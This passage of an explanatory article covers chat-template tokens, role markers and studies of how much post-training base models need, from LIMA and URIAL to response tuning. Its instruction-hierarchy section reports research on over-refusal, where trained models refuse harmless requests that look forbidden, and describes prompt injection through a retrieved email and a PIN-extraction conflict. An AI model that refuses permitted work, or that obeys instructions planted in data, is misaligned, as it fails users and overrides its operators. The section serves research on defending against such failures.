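| Message-end token | Software | No |
| Message-start token, the word "assistant" | Software | No |
| Channel token, the word "final", content-start token | Model | Depends |
| 2, +, space, 2, =, space, 4, full stop | Model | Depends |
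| Message-end token | Software, replacing a stop token | Depends |
| Message-start token, the word "user", content-start token | Software | No |
| What, about, space, 9, /, space, 2, ? | Person | No |
| Message-end token | Software | No |
| Message-start token, the word "assistant" | Software | No |
| Channel token, the word "final", content-start token | Model | Yes |
| 9, /, space, 2, =, space, 4, full stop, 5, full stop | Model | Yes |
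| Stop token | Model | Yes |

The target at each position is the token that comes next. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used fine-tuning program, calls this a one-token shift. After the second "assistant", the target is the channel token. After the last full stop, the target is the stop token. Where the table has "No", the training code gives the position a dummy label and excludes it from the loss. These tokens are still part of the model's input, and they affect every later prediction.

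Developers differ over which assistant replies in a conversation to train the model on. According to *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook *RLHF Book*, some train on only the last reply, while others train on every assistant reply and mask only the user's messages. Those who train on only the last reply can still use the whole conversation by splitting it into several examples that each end in a different reply.

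The choice matters in Harmony because OpenAI recommends ending a reply with the stop token when it is a training target, but with the message-end token once it becomes part of the history. If a developer trained on every reply in a stored conversation, the model would learn to end finished answers with a token that doesn't make the software stop generating. Splitting the conversation into separate examples avoids this.

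Actual gpt-oss output has more structure than the table shows, because the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI prints the token numbers of a complete reply to "What is 2 + 2?". Of the reply's 36 tokens, 18 are reasoning, 10 belong to the template, and 8 make up the answer that the user sees.

### Whose turn comes next

An end-of-turn token prevents the model from writing the user's message because the software stops generating text when the token appears. The person then types a message, and the software adds the user header. The model never has to produce that header, but it may still be able to. When the software ignored Llama 3's end-of-turn token, the assistant went on to generate further messages.

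The separator that a base model learns in pretraining comes only at the end of a document, such as a chat log or a quiz sheet, so it doesn't mark where each turn in a conversation ends. After any reply before the end of the log, a model that predicts the text well writes the user's next message.

A document separator also signals that the text before it no longer matters. During pretraining, some developers enforce this by preventing the model from attending to text before the separator. But the subject of a conversation usually stays the same when the speaker changes. For example, a model can't interpret "What about 9 / 2?" without the earlier question.

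None of this depends on which token developers choose. The template for Tülu, the Allen Institute's assistant, ends each reply with the ordinary end-of-text token. This works because that token follows the replies in the fine-tuning examples.

Harmony uses separate tokens for ending a message and for handing over control, since the model may write several messages in one turn. It also has a stop token for tool calls. If the model needs the weather in San Francisco, it writes a request followed by this token. The software runs the weather function, adds the result as a message labelled with the function's name, and opens another assistant message. The model therefore has to learn which token hands over to the person and which to a program.

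### How a new marker gets its effect

A model represents each token in its vocabulary as an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. When developers add a token after pretraining, or reserve one that pretraining never uses, its embedding has no learned meaning. They can initialize it with random numbers or with the average of existing tokens' embeddings.

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes both methods. Poolside, which builds coding models, reserved tokens for marking assistant messages, reasoning and tool calls, gave them random embeddings, and left these unchanged until the first stage of post-training. This worked in Laguna XS.2, which has 33.4 billion parameters. In Laguna M.1, which has 225.8 billion, the mismatch between the random embeddings and the trained ones caused gradient spikes (sudden, very large corrections to the parameters) and dead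 experts. Both models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. A dead expert is one that the router has stopped using.

Poolside's remedy had two parts. It set each new embedding to the average of the ordinary tokens that would otherwise spell out the marker. The tag that opens a reasoning block would take three, so

e_new = (e_1 + e_2 + e_3) / 3

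Poolside then trained for 100 steps with the network frozen except for the input embeddings and the final layer, which scores possible next tokens. This let the new tokens adapt before their errors affected anything else. Poolside found that this method gave the most stable training and the fewest badly formatted tool calls from the start.

It applied both measures together and published no error rates, so it's unclear how much each contributed. Size may not fully explain the difference between the models, since M.1 also had a different design and had already been unstable in pretraining.

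Averaging gives a marker roughly the meaning of its spelling, but the model must still learn what to write after it. In an exercise in The RLHF Book, readers can watch this happen by training OLMo 2 1B, a small base model, on example conversations and printing its outputs every 50 steps. Before this training, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and writes malformed role markers. It seems to treat the template as another text pattern to imitate. After a few hundred steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops.

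This is a classroom demonstration on one small model, but it fits the Baidu result, in which a correctly placed stop token had no effect until training required the model to predict it. A template the model wasn't trained on doesn't fix even the boundary failures. Published base models are not always a reliable test of this, because the pretraining data for some may have included chat templates. Qwen's base models come with a chat template, although Hugging Face warns that developers who fine-tune them must still set the matching stop token.

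The choice of symbols is mostly arbitrary before training. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* allows developers to fine-tune pretrained Gemma models with any scheme of control tokens, provided they use the same one afterward. Meaningless tags can work almost as well as "user" and "assistant". The choice is fixed after training because, as Raschka explains in *why prompt templates matter*, a model learns what the token numbers mean along with the rest of its parameters. For example, the template in Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* labels replies "model" where Harmony has "assistant", so the two formats aren't interchangeable for a model, even though a person can easily read either.

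Poolside reports that a missing newline or a trailing space can make a model much worse after reinforcement learning. Its software therefore checks that the chat template exactly reproduces the text from training.

A marker can also come to control what the model writes. In Laguna's template, the software can open a reasoning block just before the reply begins, and the model then reasons before it answers. If the software inserts only the closing tag, the model answers directly. The model learned this because Poolside left empty reasoning blocks out of the fine-tuning data, so an open block always contained reasoning. This control isn't always reliable in other models. Google warns that the larger Gemma 4 models sometimes start reasoning even when reasoning is turned off, and suggests adding an empty block to the prompt.

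### The same error under another label

A stronger test of whether role markers affect content is to keep the text the same and change only its label. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) did this by inserting a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning while it was working through problems. They kept only the problems on which the model continued without correcting the step. Then they asked it to audit its reasoning and name any wrong intermediate result.

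In the baseline condition, the false claim appeared only in the model's reasoning. In the other four, the prompt also contained an exact copy of it, either as a user message, as a user message beginning with "Wait", as the output of a calculator, or inside a memory block in a system message. Another model judged whether the response explicitly identified the claim as wrong. Each of the 12 combinations of model and task had 30 problems. The table shows the percentage of responses that identified the error for some of these combinations.

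| Model and task | Reasoning only | Plain user message | Tool result | System memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0.0 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0.0 | 93.3 | 26.7 | 76.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 76.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |

At least one new label produced a statistically significant gain in 10 of the 12 combinations, or 9 after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the two exceptions, one involving gpt-oss-20B, the model already caught most of the errors, so it had less room to improve.

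An obvious objection is that the copy simply points to the mistake. Chen and colleagues tested this by placing a copy in the same position but still labelling it as the model's own reasoning. The detection rate rose by only 6.7 points, and moving the copy to system memory added another 46.7. They also varied the wrapping around the claim for Qwen2.5-72B:

| Wrapping | Errors identified |
|---|---|
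| No copy | 5 of 30 |
| Square brackets | 10 of 30 |
| The prefix "NOTE:" | 11 of 30 |
| A tag that names no role | 12 of 30 |
| A memory block in a system message | 21 of 30 |

So nearly half of the gain came from a boundary with no role. Chen and colleagues attribute the rest to the role, but the last step also introduces the word "memory". When they replaced that word with a nonsense tag and kept the system role, the gain was smaller, so ordinary wording accounts for part of the gain.

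The effect also depends on how the request to audit is worded. Across five wordings, the gain from the memory label ranged from 6.7 to 53.3 points, and the main experiment used the wording with the largest gain. It seems well established that the label helps, at least for models that miss many errors in the baseline condition, but the exact size of the gain is not well established.

A new label made the models more likely to mention the false step, but when Chen and colleagues scored only the final answer, the changes were too small to be statistically significant. The models often recalculated correctly without mentioning the false step. The label therefore changed the content of the responses without making them much more truthful.

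Chen and colleagues think instruction tuning causes the effect because it gives a model a lot of practice in responding to what users, systems and tools present, and little in disputing its own reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test any base models. If a base model showed the same differences, that would be evidence against it.

### Asking an assistant to play the user

A role label is not enough to determine how a speaker behaves. Developers often test AI agents on simulated customers or students, but an assistant model told to play these users is usually too polite, too talkative and too patient to be convincing.

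Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the source of this in the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. They gave Qwen 3.5 9B 720 real conversations and had it reflect on each one twice, as the user and as the assistant. They then averaged the difference in activations at the start of the two reflections:

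v = average of (h_user − h_assistant)

Both reflections concern the same conversation, so the topic should largely cancel out and leave a direction that represents the user's role. This direction pointed away from most of the 20 assistant-like traits compared with it, including being cooperative and accommodating, although the relationships were modest.

Adding a multiple of v to the model's activations as it generated text also pushed it toward the user's role. When the goal was to assemble flat-pack furniture, the unmodified model wrote a formal request for help with reviewing the manual, organising the parts and putting everything together correctly and securely. With v added, it wrote "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture" and asked for guidance.

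The results were less convincing over whole conversations. In a mathematics-tutoring test, Jeong and colleagues compared simulated students with real ones.

| Share of student messages with | Real students | Simulated | Simulated, strong push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |
| A misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| An expression of doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |

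The push made misunderstandings almost as common as in real students, but it made mistakes and doubt more common than in real students and hardly reduced the excess of questions. In a separate test, the model had to predict when real users would abandon a conversation. The share of conversations it expected users to abandon rose from 48% to 67%, but it got no better at predicting when they would leave. It often predicted that they would leave in the first few turns, although all of them had stayed for eight.

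Information about the particular student helped more than a general push toward "user". The push raised average similarity to the real student from 2.61 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. A prompt that described the student's style and knowledge, gave the length of the real messages and asked the model to reason first reached 3.50 without any push. When Jeong and colleagues combined a strong push with such profiles, the simulated students became less like the individuals described. Activation along the user direction also declined as conversations went on, even with a full profile in the prompt.

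A simulator normally writes the user's lines in turns that the template labels "assistant". Instruction tuning also usually masks real user messages, so the model gets little training in writing them. Both probably contribute to the bias, and the study doesn't separate their effects. But a role instruction clearly doesn't replace the persona that post-training built.

### Instructions and quoted data

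Role markers also label how much authority a piece of text has. For example, an assistant may open an email for its user that contains the sentence "forward this to everyone". The assistant should be able to summarise that sentence without obeying it. The template can put the email in a tool message, but the email's words are the same tokens that would form an instruction anywhere else.

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the roles by authority. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use the order system, developer, user, tool. They define the rule by starting with all possible responses and narrowing the set one role at a time. If B is the set still allowed and C is the set that satisfies the next role's instructions, then

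new B = B ∩ C if at least one response satisfies both, and otherwise new B = B

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, no response can satisfy both instructions, so the assistant should disregard the user's. If the user asks only for a reply in French, the assistant should comply. But if the user asks for the PIN and a reply in French, the formula, read literally, would discard both requests, because it treats everything a role asks for as a single set. A sensible system has to judge each instruction separately.

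Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to follow the hierarchy. Each task had a simple high-priority instruction, such as to include a certain word, and another model wrote lower-priority messages that conflicted with it. A short program checked whether the response followed the high-priority instruction. The tasks were deliberately easy so that a failure would reflect a wrong choice between instructions rather than a lack of ability.

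| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-priority instruction followed, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe behavior with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Internal test of resistance to instructions in tool output | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Public test of the same kind, CyberSecEval 2 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

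The model had roles both before and after this training, so the gains come from training it to respect them. The gains extended to tests unlike the training tasks, including safety conversations that no simple program could grade. The perfect score on the internal test is less impressive than it looks because the test is a fixed set of examples. The gain on CyberSecEval 2 was only three points. The model did not improve on conflicts between system and developer messages, scoring 0.86 both times, and it did slightly worse in ordinary conversation.

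This training can also teach a model to refuse too often. If passwords appear in the examples only when the model should protect them, it can score well by refusing whenever it sees one. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these requests out, the score for following the hierarchy rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but the score for avoiding unnecessary refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness on safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613. They criticise a similar 2025 method by Zheng and colleagues as more prone to unnecessary refusals.

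Software can add some protection without retraining. Repeating the higher-priority instruction after the lower-priority text made the original GPT-5-Mini more reliable but slightly less capable. In the retrained model, such measures generally reduced capability more and improved reliability less than in the original, and some made it less reliable.

Another approach is to put the label on every token. As Guo and colleagues describe it, Wu and colleagues (2024) learned a separate embedding for each role and added it to the embedding of each token in the message:

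input = e(token) + r(role)

A word in an email then has a different representation from the same word in a system message, even thousands of tokens after the marker. The model still has to learn how to use the difference.

A passage's role alone also doesn't determine whether it is an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that an assistant retrieves for its user. The email is only information in one conversation, but in another the same text implies that the assistant should share project details, which the system message forbids. The model has to infer from the context what, if anything, the email implies it should do before it can apply any ranking.

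More roles also make the rule harder to learn. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training data for five levels, any two of which can conflict, making ten pairs. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that even with fewer levels, a model can give too much weight to a user's request despite the system message. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) replaces fixed roles with numbers, so an instruction labelled 82 outranks one labelled 61. Only the order of the numbers should matter, but current models behave differently when the numbers change and their order stays the same.

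## How much training does a base model need before it follows instructions?

Special tokens get their effects from training, so it matters how much training an assistant needs and what that training adds. If a few examples are enough, the base model must already have most of an assistant's ability to answer, and post-training mainly has to bring it out.

To make InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues did instruction tuning on about 13,000 prompts, then used 33,000 prompts with ranked responses to train a reward model and another 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Their contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, a model of the same size, in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

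The training also cut the rate of invented information on tasks with a supplied text, from GPT-3's 41% to 21%. The trained model gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. When prompted to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs, but it did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

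The kind of data mattered too. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language-processing tasks rewritten as instructions. Compared with a model fine-tuned only on the contractors' responses, InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons, the FLAN model 30% and the T0 model 27%. InstructGPT could also follow some instructions about code or in languages other than English, although its fine-tuning data contained very few of either. This suggests that it drew on something it learned in pretraining.

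### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this suspicion into the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that nearly everything a model knows and can do comes from pretraining. Later training only shows it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". For the mixture of document kinds, this means that post-training changes the weight of each kind but not how a document of that kind continues. In the invented example about the First World War, moving all the weight to interviews with historians would raise the chance of an answer from 0.23 to 0.90 without teaching the model any history.

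If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. They wanted varied prompts but a uniform style of response, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were very short or written in the first person. They also put a new end-of-turn token after each message, because the existing end-of-text token might have kept other meanings from pretraining.

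Crowd workers compared responses to 300 test prompts. They rated LIMA's response as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58%, and DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's response to LIMA's in the other 57% of cases. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset.

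Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples left ChatGPT's ratings of its responses about the same, but filtering the examples for quality raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale.

Adding a few conversations to LIMA's training data greatly improved its performance in dialogue. When it had been trained only on single exchanges, it failed in 15 of 42 turns in the researchers' test conversations. After they added 30 conversations to the training data, it failed in 1 of 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The test covered only ten conversations, but the drop in failures is too large to dismiss. The first version had already learned to use an end-of-turn token, so the token alone wasn't enough to keep a conversation going.

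### Three examples in a prompt

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how often post-training changes a model's choice of token. They had Llama-2-7B-chat, Meta's assistant, respond to 1,000 prompts by always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base version the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the assistant's choice. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and in the top three in 92.2%.

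The tokens that changed most were words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", while factual words usually stayed the same. Given a question and the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could produce a fluent answer. The differences were largest in the first few tokens and shrank as the response went on.

But this comparison makes the two models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model always continues the assistant's text, so its own choices never affect later tokens. If it independently agreed with the assistant on 77.7% of tokens, its chance of matching the first 20 would be 0.777^20, or about 0.6%. The true chance is probably lower, since the disagreements cluster at the start. An early token can determine whether the document is an answer or a list of further questions, so a few changes can have a large effect.

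Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same effect with a prompt called URIAL. Its roughly 1,000 tokens contain general instructions for an assistant and three sample exchanges. Each sample answer addresses the question in a friendly way, gives details, often in a numbered list, and ends with a short summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety. The table gives the averages. "Template only" means a prompt with no examples, just ordinary-text headings that mark where the answer should go.

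| Base model | Template only | URIAL, three examples | Tuned assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not tested | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18 when the examples were written plainly instead of restyled. Much of URIAL's gain therefore came from the style of its examples, which was bound to raise scores because the scoring included engagement and clarity.

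The safety scores are more relevant to special tokens. Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 with the template alone and 4.29 with URIAL. One of URIAL's three examples responds to a request for ways to torture a friend by raising the ethical problem and suggesting alternatives. The template marked where the answer should go, but the base model still complied with almost any request. Adding ordinary text changed what it would say. This fits the hypothesis that markers alone can't fix content failures, but it isn't a complete test because Lin and colleagues didn't report results without the template.

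URIAL did worse on a harder test. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared base models prompted with URIAL to their official assistants on MT-Bench, which asks a question and then a follow-up. On the first question, the prompted models came fairly close, but only Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B matched their assistants, and Lin and colleagues had already used both. On the follow-up, the prompted models did much worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because URIAL contains no example of a longer conversation, which would fit with LIMA's improvement after training on 30 conversations.

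A prompt that hints at the content of the response can bring base models closer to assistants. When Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) added rough hints of this kind in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, the base models' responses resembled those of assistants as closely as the assistants' responses resembled one another. They take this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, and it does suggest that assistants say little that a base model couldn't say. But the hints supply part of the content, so whoever writes them must already know roughly what a good answer would contain.

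Lin and colleagues themselves say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need training.

### Answers without questions

Instruction tuning seems to teach two things, what a good response looks like and which response belongs to which instruction. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed the second part. They took LIMA's data, including the 30 conversations, and replaced every instruction with an empty string. The template and the stop token stayed in place. Instead of minimizing the average of −log p(response | instruction), this method, called response tuning, minimizes the average of

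−log p(response | empty string)

This training includes no questions, so the model can't learn from it how questions relate to answers. Hewitt and colleagues compared the model with an ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same base model on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a language model to pick the better of two responses and corrects for their length. Two equally good models would each win half the time.

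| Win rate against the instruction-tuned version | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Response tuning | 43.3% | 43.7% |

Pairing questions with answers therefore added little. A further test suggests this is because base models already usually give a higher probability to the response that matches an instruction. Hewitt and colleagues gave models an instruction and compared the probability of its real response with that of a good response to a different instruction. The real response had the higher probability in 80.4% of cases for the base version of Llama-2-7B and 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%.

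A base model already tends to rank answers that fit a question above answers that don't, but it gives all assistant-like answers a low probability compared with other continuations. For example, it might give the right answer a probability of one in a million, a wrong but well-written answer one in a billion, and another question one in ten. The model ranks the two answers correctly, but it is far more likely to write another question than either of them. Training on answers alone can make both answers much more likely without changing their order.

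The model might still have learned the pairing in two obvious ways. First, some responses begin by restating the question. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 find and rewrite the 99 responses that did this, and response tuning on the new data still had a win rate of 43.3% for OLMo. Second, the model might infer what to do from the words "user" and "assistant" in the template. When they replaced these words with the tags A and B and repeated the Llama experiment, response tuning had a win rate of 41.8%, nearly the same as before. The role names might help slightly, but they can't account for the 41-point rise over the base model.

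### Poems, arithmetic and chess

Response tuning still shows the model what good answers to many kinds of question look like. Hewitt and colleagues also removed this variety by training on one narrow task at a time. One dataset contained 571 poems, each paired with an instruction to write a poem with its title. Another held 1,000 solutions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. The others contained short Python programs, recipes and chess games.

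| Training data | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Arithmetic problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems still answered in prose when asked how the US states got their names, explaining that the names generally came from geographical features or early settlers. The model trained on arithmetic often ended unrelated answers with four hash signs and a number, which is how the GSM8K dataset marks its final results. It used the dataset's full style only for instructions that closely resembled GSM8K's word problems.

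The chess model answered the question about state names with a game beginning "1. e4 e5". Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because nearly all chess games start with one of a few moves, so the model comes to give almost all the probability to one first token, whatever the question is. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that the first tokens matter most.

The chess result is also the best evidence in these experiments that learning a template is not enough for instruction following. All five datasets used the same role markers and stop token, but the model trained on chess stayed close to the base model, while the others gained more. The successful datasets must have added something else, probably a tendency to begin with ordinary helpful text.

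These models are still much worse than an instruction-tuned one. A 23.7% win rate means losing about three out of four comparisons to a 7-billion-parameter model that was itself tuned on only about a thousand examples. The win rate is surprising mainly because none of the training was meant to produce general answers.

### Three hand-written rules

Lin and colleagues found only a small number of token changes, but that doesn't prove the changes are simple. A weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, and it could still be very hard to say which of the other 5% to change, as Hewitt and colleagues point out. To test directly whether the changes are simple, Hewitt and colleagues wrote them by hand, without changing Llama-2-7B's parameters.

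They combined the base model's probabilities with those from a set of rules:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here x is the text so far, w is a possible next token, and Z(x) is the sum of the products over all tokens, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. The rules give each token a score s, and p_rules is proportional to e^s. A score of 1 therefore multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7, and a score of −5 divides it by about 148. There are three rules:

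- The stop token's score is 15n/250, where n is the length of the response so far.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed score at every step. "I" gets −5 and "should" gets −6, because the base model often used these words to refuse harmless requests. An angle bracket gets −4, which discourages the model from writing new role markers. Line breaks, list symbols and the exclamation mark get +1.
- Every token that the response already contains gets −1.5, which makes repetition less likely.

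Suppose the base model gives the stop token a probability of 0.001 at every step. The first rule alone raises this to about 0.02 after 50 tokens, 0.29 after 100 and 0.99 after 200. It makes longer responses increasingly unlikely, whether or not the answer is complete.

| Rules applied to Llama-2-7B | Win rate against the instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| All three | 24.4% |
| Without the stop-token rule | 10.4% |
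| Without the fixed scores | 16.3% |
| Without the penalty on repeated tokens | 14.3% |

Removing the stop-token rule eliminates 14 of the 22 points that the rules gained, more than removing any other rule. The stop-token rule is therefore necessary for most of the gain, but it isn't sufficient, because models that kept it but lacked one of the others also did much worse than the model with all the rules. Hewitt and colleagues didn't test the stop-token rule alone, so its separate contribution is unknown. In the Baidu experiment, by contrast, training on the stop token accounted for nearly all of the gain, because Baidu's model was already putting the right answer first.

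The rules also show that a model can win comparisons without reliably giving good answers. Hewitt and colleagues printed three of the model's responses and judged only one, an explanation of kickball, to be a good answer. When asked how the states got their names, the model wrote about the size and population of the United States. Nobody trained the model to follow instructions, but the rules contain a fair amount of human knowledge about how base models fail, because the researchers chose the tokens and weights by trying them on practice instructions.

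### Where more training keeps helping

Most of the evidence so far comes from judgements about which response is better. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models for tasks with more objective tests, including mathematics, coding and questions that take several steps. Performance P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

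P ∝ D^(1/b)

Each doubling of the data multiplies performance by the same factor, 2^(1/b), which would be about 1.19 if b were 4. This can't continue forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the pattern held up to the full size of the datasets tested, which ranged from 2,700 to 15,000 examples.

They also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors fell sharply after only 100 examples and then changed little, while reasoning errors kept falling. So after a little training, a model can write answers that look like solutions, but many of them are still wrong.

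In the clearest demonstration, one copy of Llama-3-8B was trained on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task. GPT-4o then judged their responses side by side.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Comparisons won by the LIMA version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% |
| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% |

On GSM8K, the LIMA version won 84.4% of comparisons but was right only 14.7% of the time, so in at least 69.7% of comparisons it won with a wrong answer. The other version had learned a terse format of short questions and calculations, which GPT-4o, the judge, evidently rated lower. GPT-4o did better on the multi-step questions, where it mostly chose the more accurate model.

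This seriously weakens the case that little training is enough, because LIMA's human comparisons, URIAL's scores and Hewitt and colleagues' win rates depend on judgements of this kind. They are good evidence that a model has learned to respond like an assistant, but much weaker evidence that its answers are right. This difference also explains how LIMA's ratings could level off while mathematics scores kept rising, since the ratings covered general helpfulness and the extra data didn't teach mathematics.

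Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether Llama-3-8B could use facts from after its pretraining. They collected 100 recent news events and put the relevant one in each prompt. The base model correctly answered 49 direct questions and 34 that required a further step, such as naming the father of a singer who had topped a chart. After training on multi-step questions about older facts, it correctly answered 86 direct questions and 71 multi-step ones. They see the improvement as a new ability to use knowledge. Some of it may just come from the model learning to treat the prompts as questions, since the base model missed about half the direct questions even though the prompt contained the answer.

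### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and its output layer multiplies h by a matrix W to get a score for every token. Chen and colleagues froze the base model's other layers and trained only an adjustment to this matrix:

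scores = (W + ΔW) h

The paper trains ΔW to match the corresponding assistant's probabilities. ΔW can change how likely each word is, but only by using the base model's own processing of the text. The paper calls anything the assistant gained beyond this "deep knowledge".

| Model | Mathematics accuracy | Truthful and informative answers | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
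| With new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B, base | 6.6% | 23% | 80% |
| With new output layer | 22.6% | 55% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 32.4% | 71% | 0% |

The new output layer eliminated harmful responses to the harmful requests in AdvBench and toxic responses on another test. In mathematics, it achieved 53% of the assistant's improvement for the smaller model and 62% for the larger. On TruthfulQA, it achieved 94% and 67%, leaving almost no gap between the smaller model and its assistant.

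In one example, the new output layer gave the base model the assistant's method but not its accuracy at adding. A shopper's three purchases cost $204, $160 and $330. The base model alone ignored the quantities and added the prices per dozen. With the new output layer, it multiplied out the three costs correctly, as the assistant did, but then gave their total as $894 instead of $694.

Content failures don't all need the same amount of training to fix. Refusing harmful requests took only a shallow change, while correct arithmetic took a deeper one. The zeros for refusal are slightly weaker evidence of a general ability to refuse than they appear, because the training and test questions came from the same four collections. Changing a single layer can also mean changing many parameters. Llama-2-7B's output layer has about 131 million, far more than the single row that belongs to a stop token.

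### Counting the missing information

Part of this dispute comes from the word "superficial", which can refer to few examples, few parameters or a change in style. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a common measure. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task, when it can use the base model for free. If T is the task, δ the target score and θ the model, then

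C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

A program that solves school mathematics problems would presumably have to be very long if it couldn't use the model. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that a short program is enough for many such tasks once the model is available.

There is no general way to find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many and measured them, which gives an upper limit on C. Some programs contain a prompt, some contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them, and others contain a set of additional parameters. They compressed the prompts and examples with the model itself, so a token to which the model gives probability q takes about −log₂ q bits, which is the pretraining loss in different units. The higher the probability the model gives a text, the less space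 the text takes.

Three base models, SmolLM3-3B and two sizes of Olmo 3, scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without adaptation. Adapting the larger Olmo model with a 4,358-bit (545-byte) program raised its score to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. The shortest programs generally used prompts. Their Python script takes up 3,704 bits, which would leave only about 650 bits for the prompt in the 545-byte program. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. Following simple format rules, such as using only lowercase letters, took larger programs, with scores peaking at slightly over a megabyte. The pretraining data, in comparison, came to tens of terabytes.

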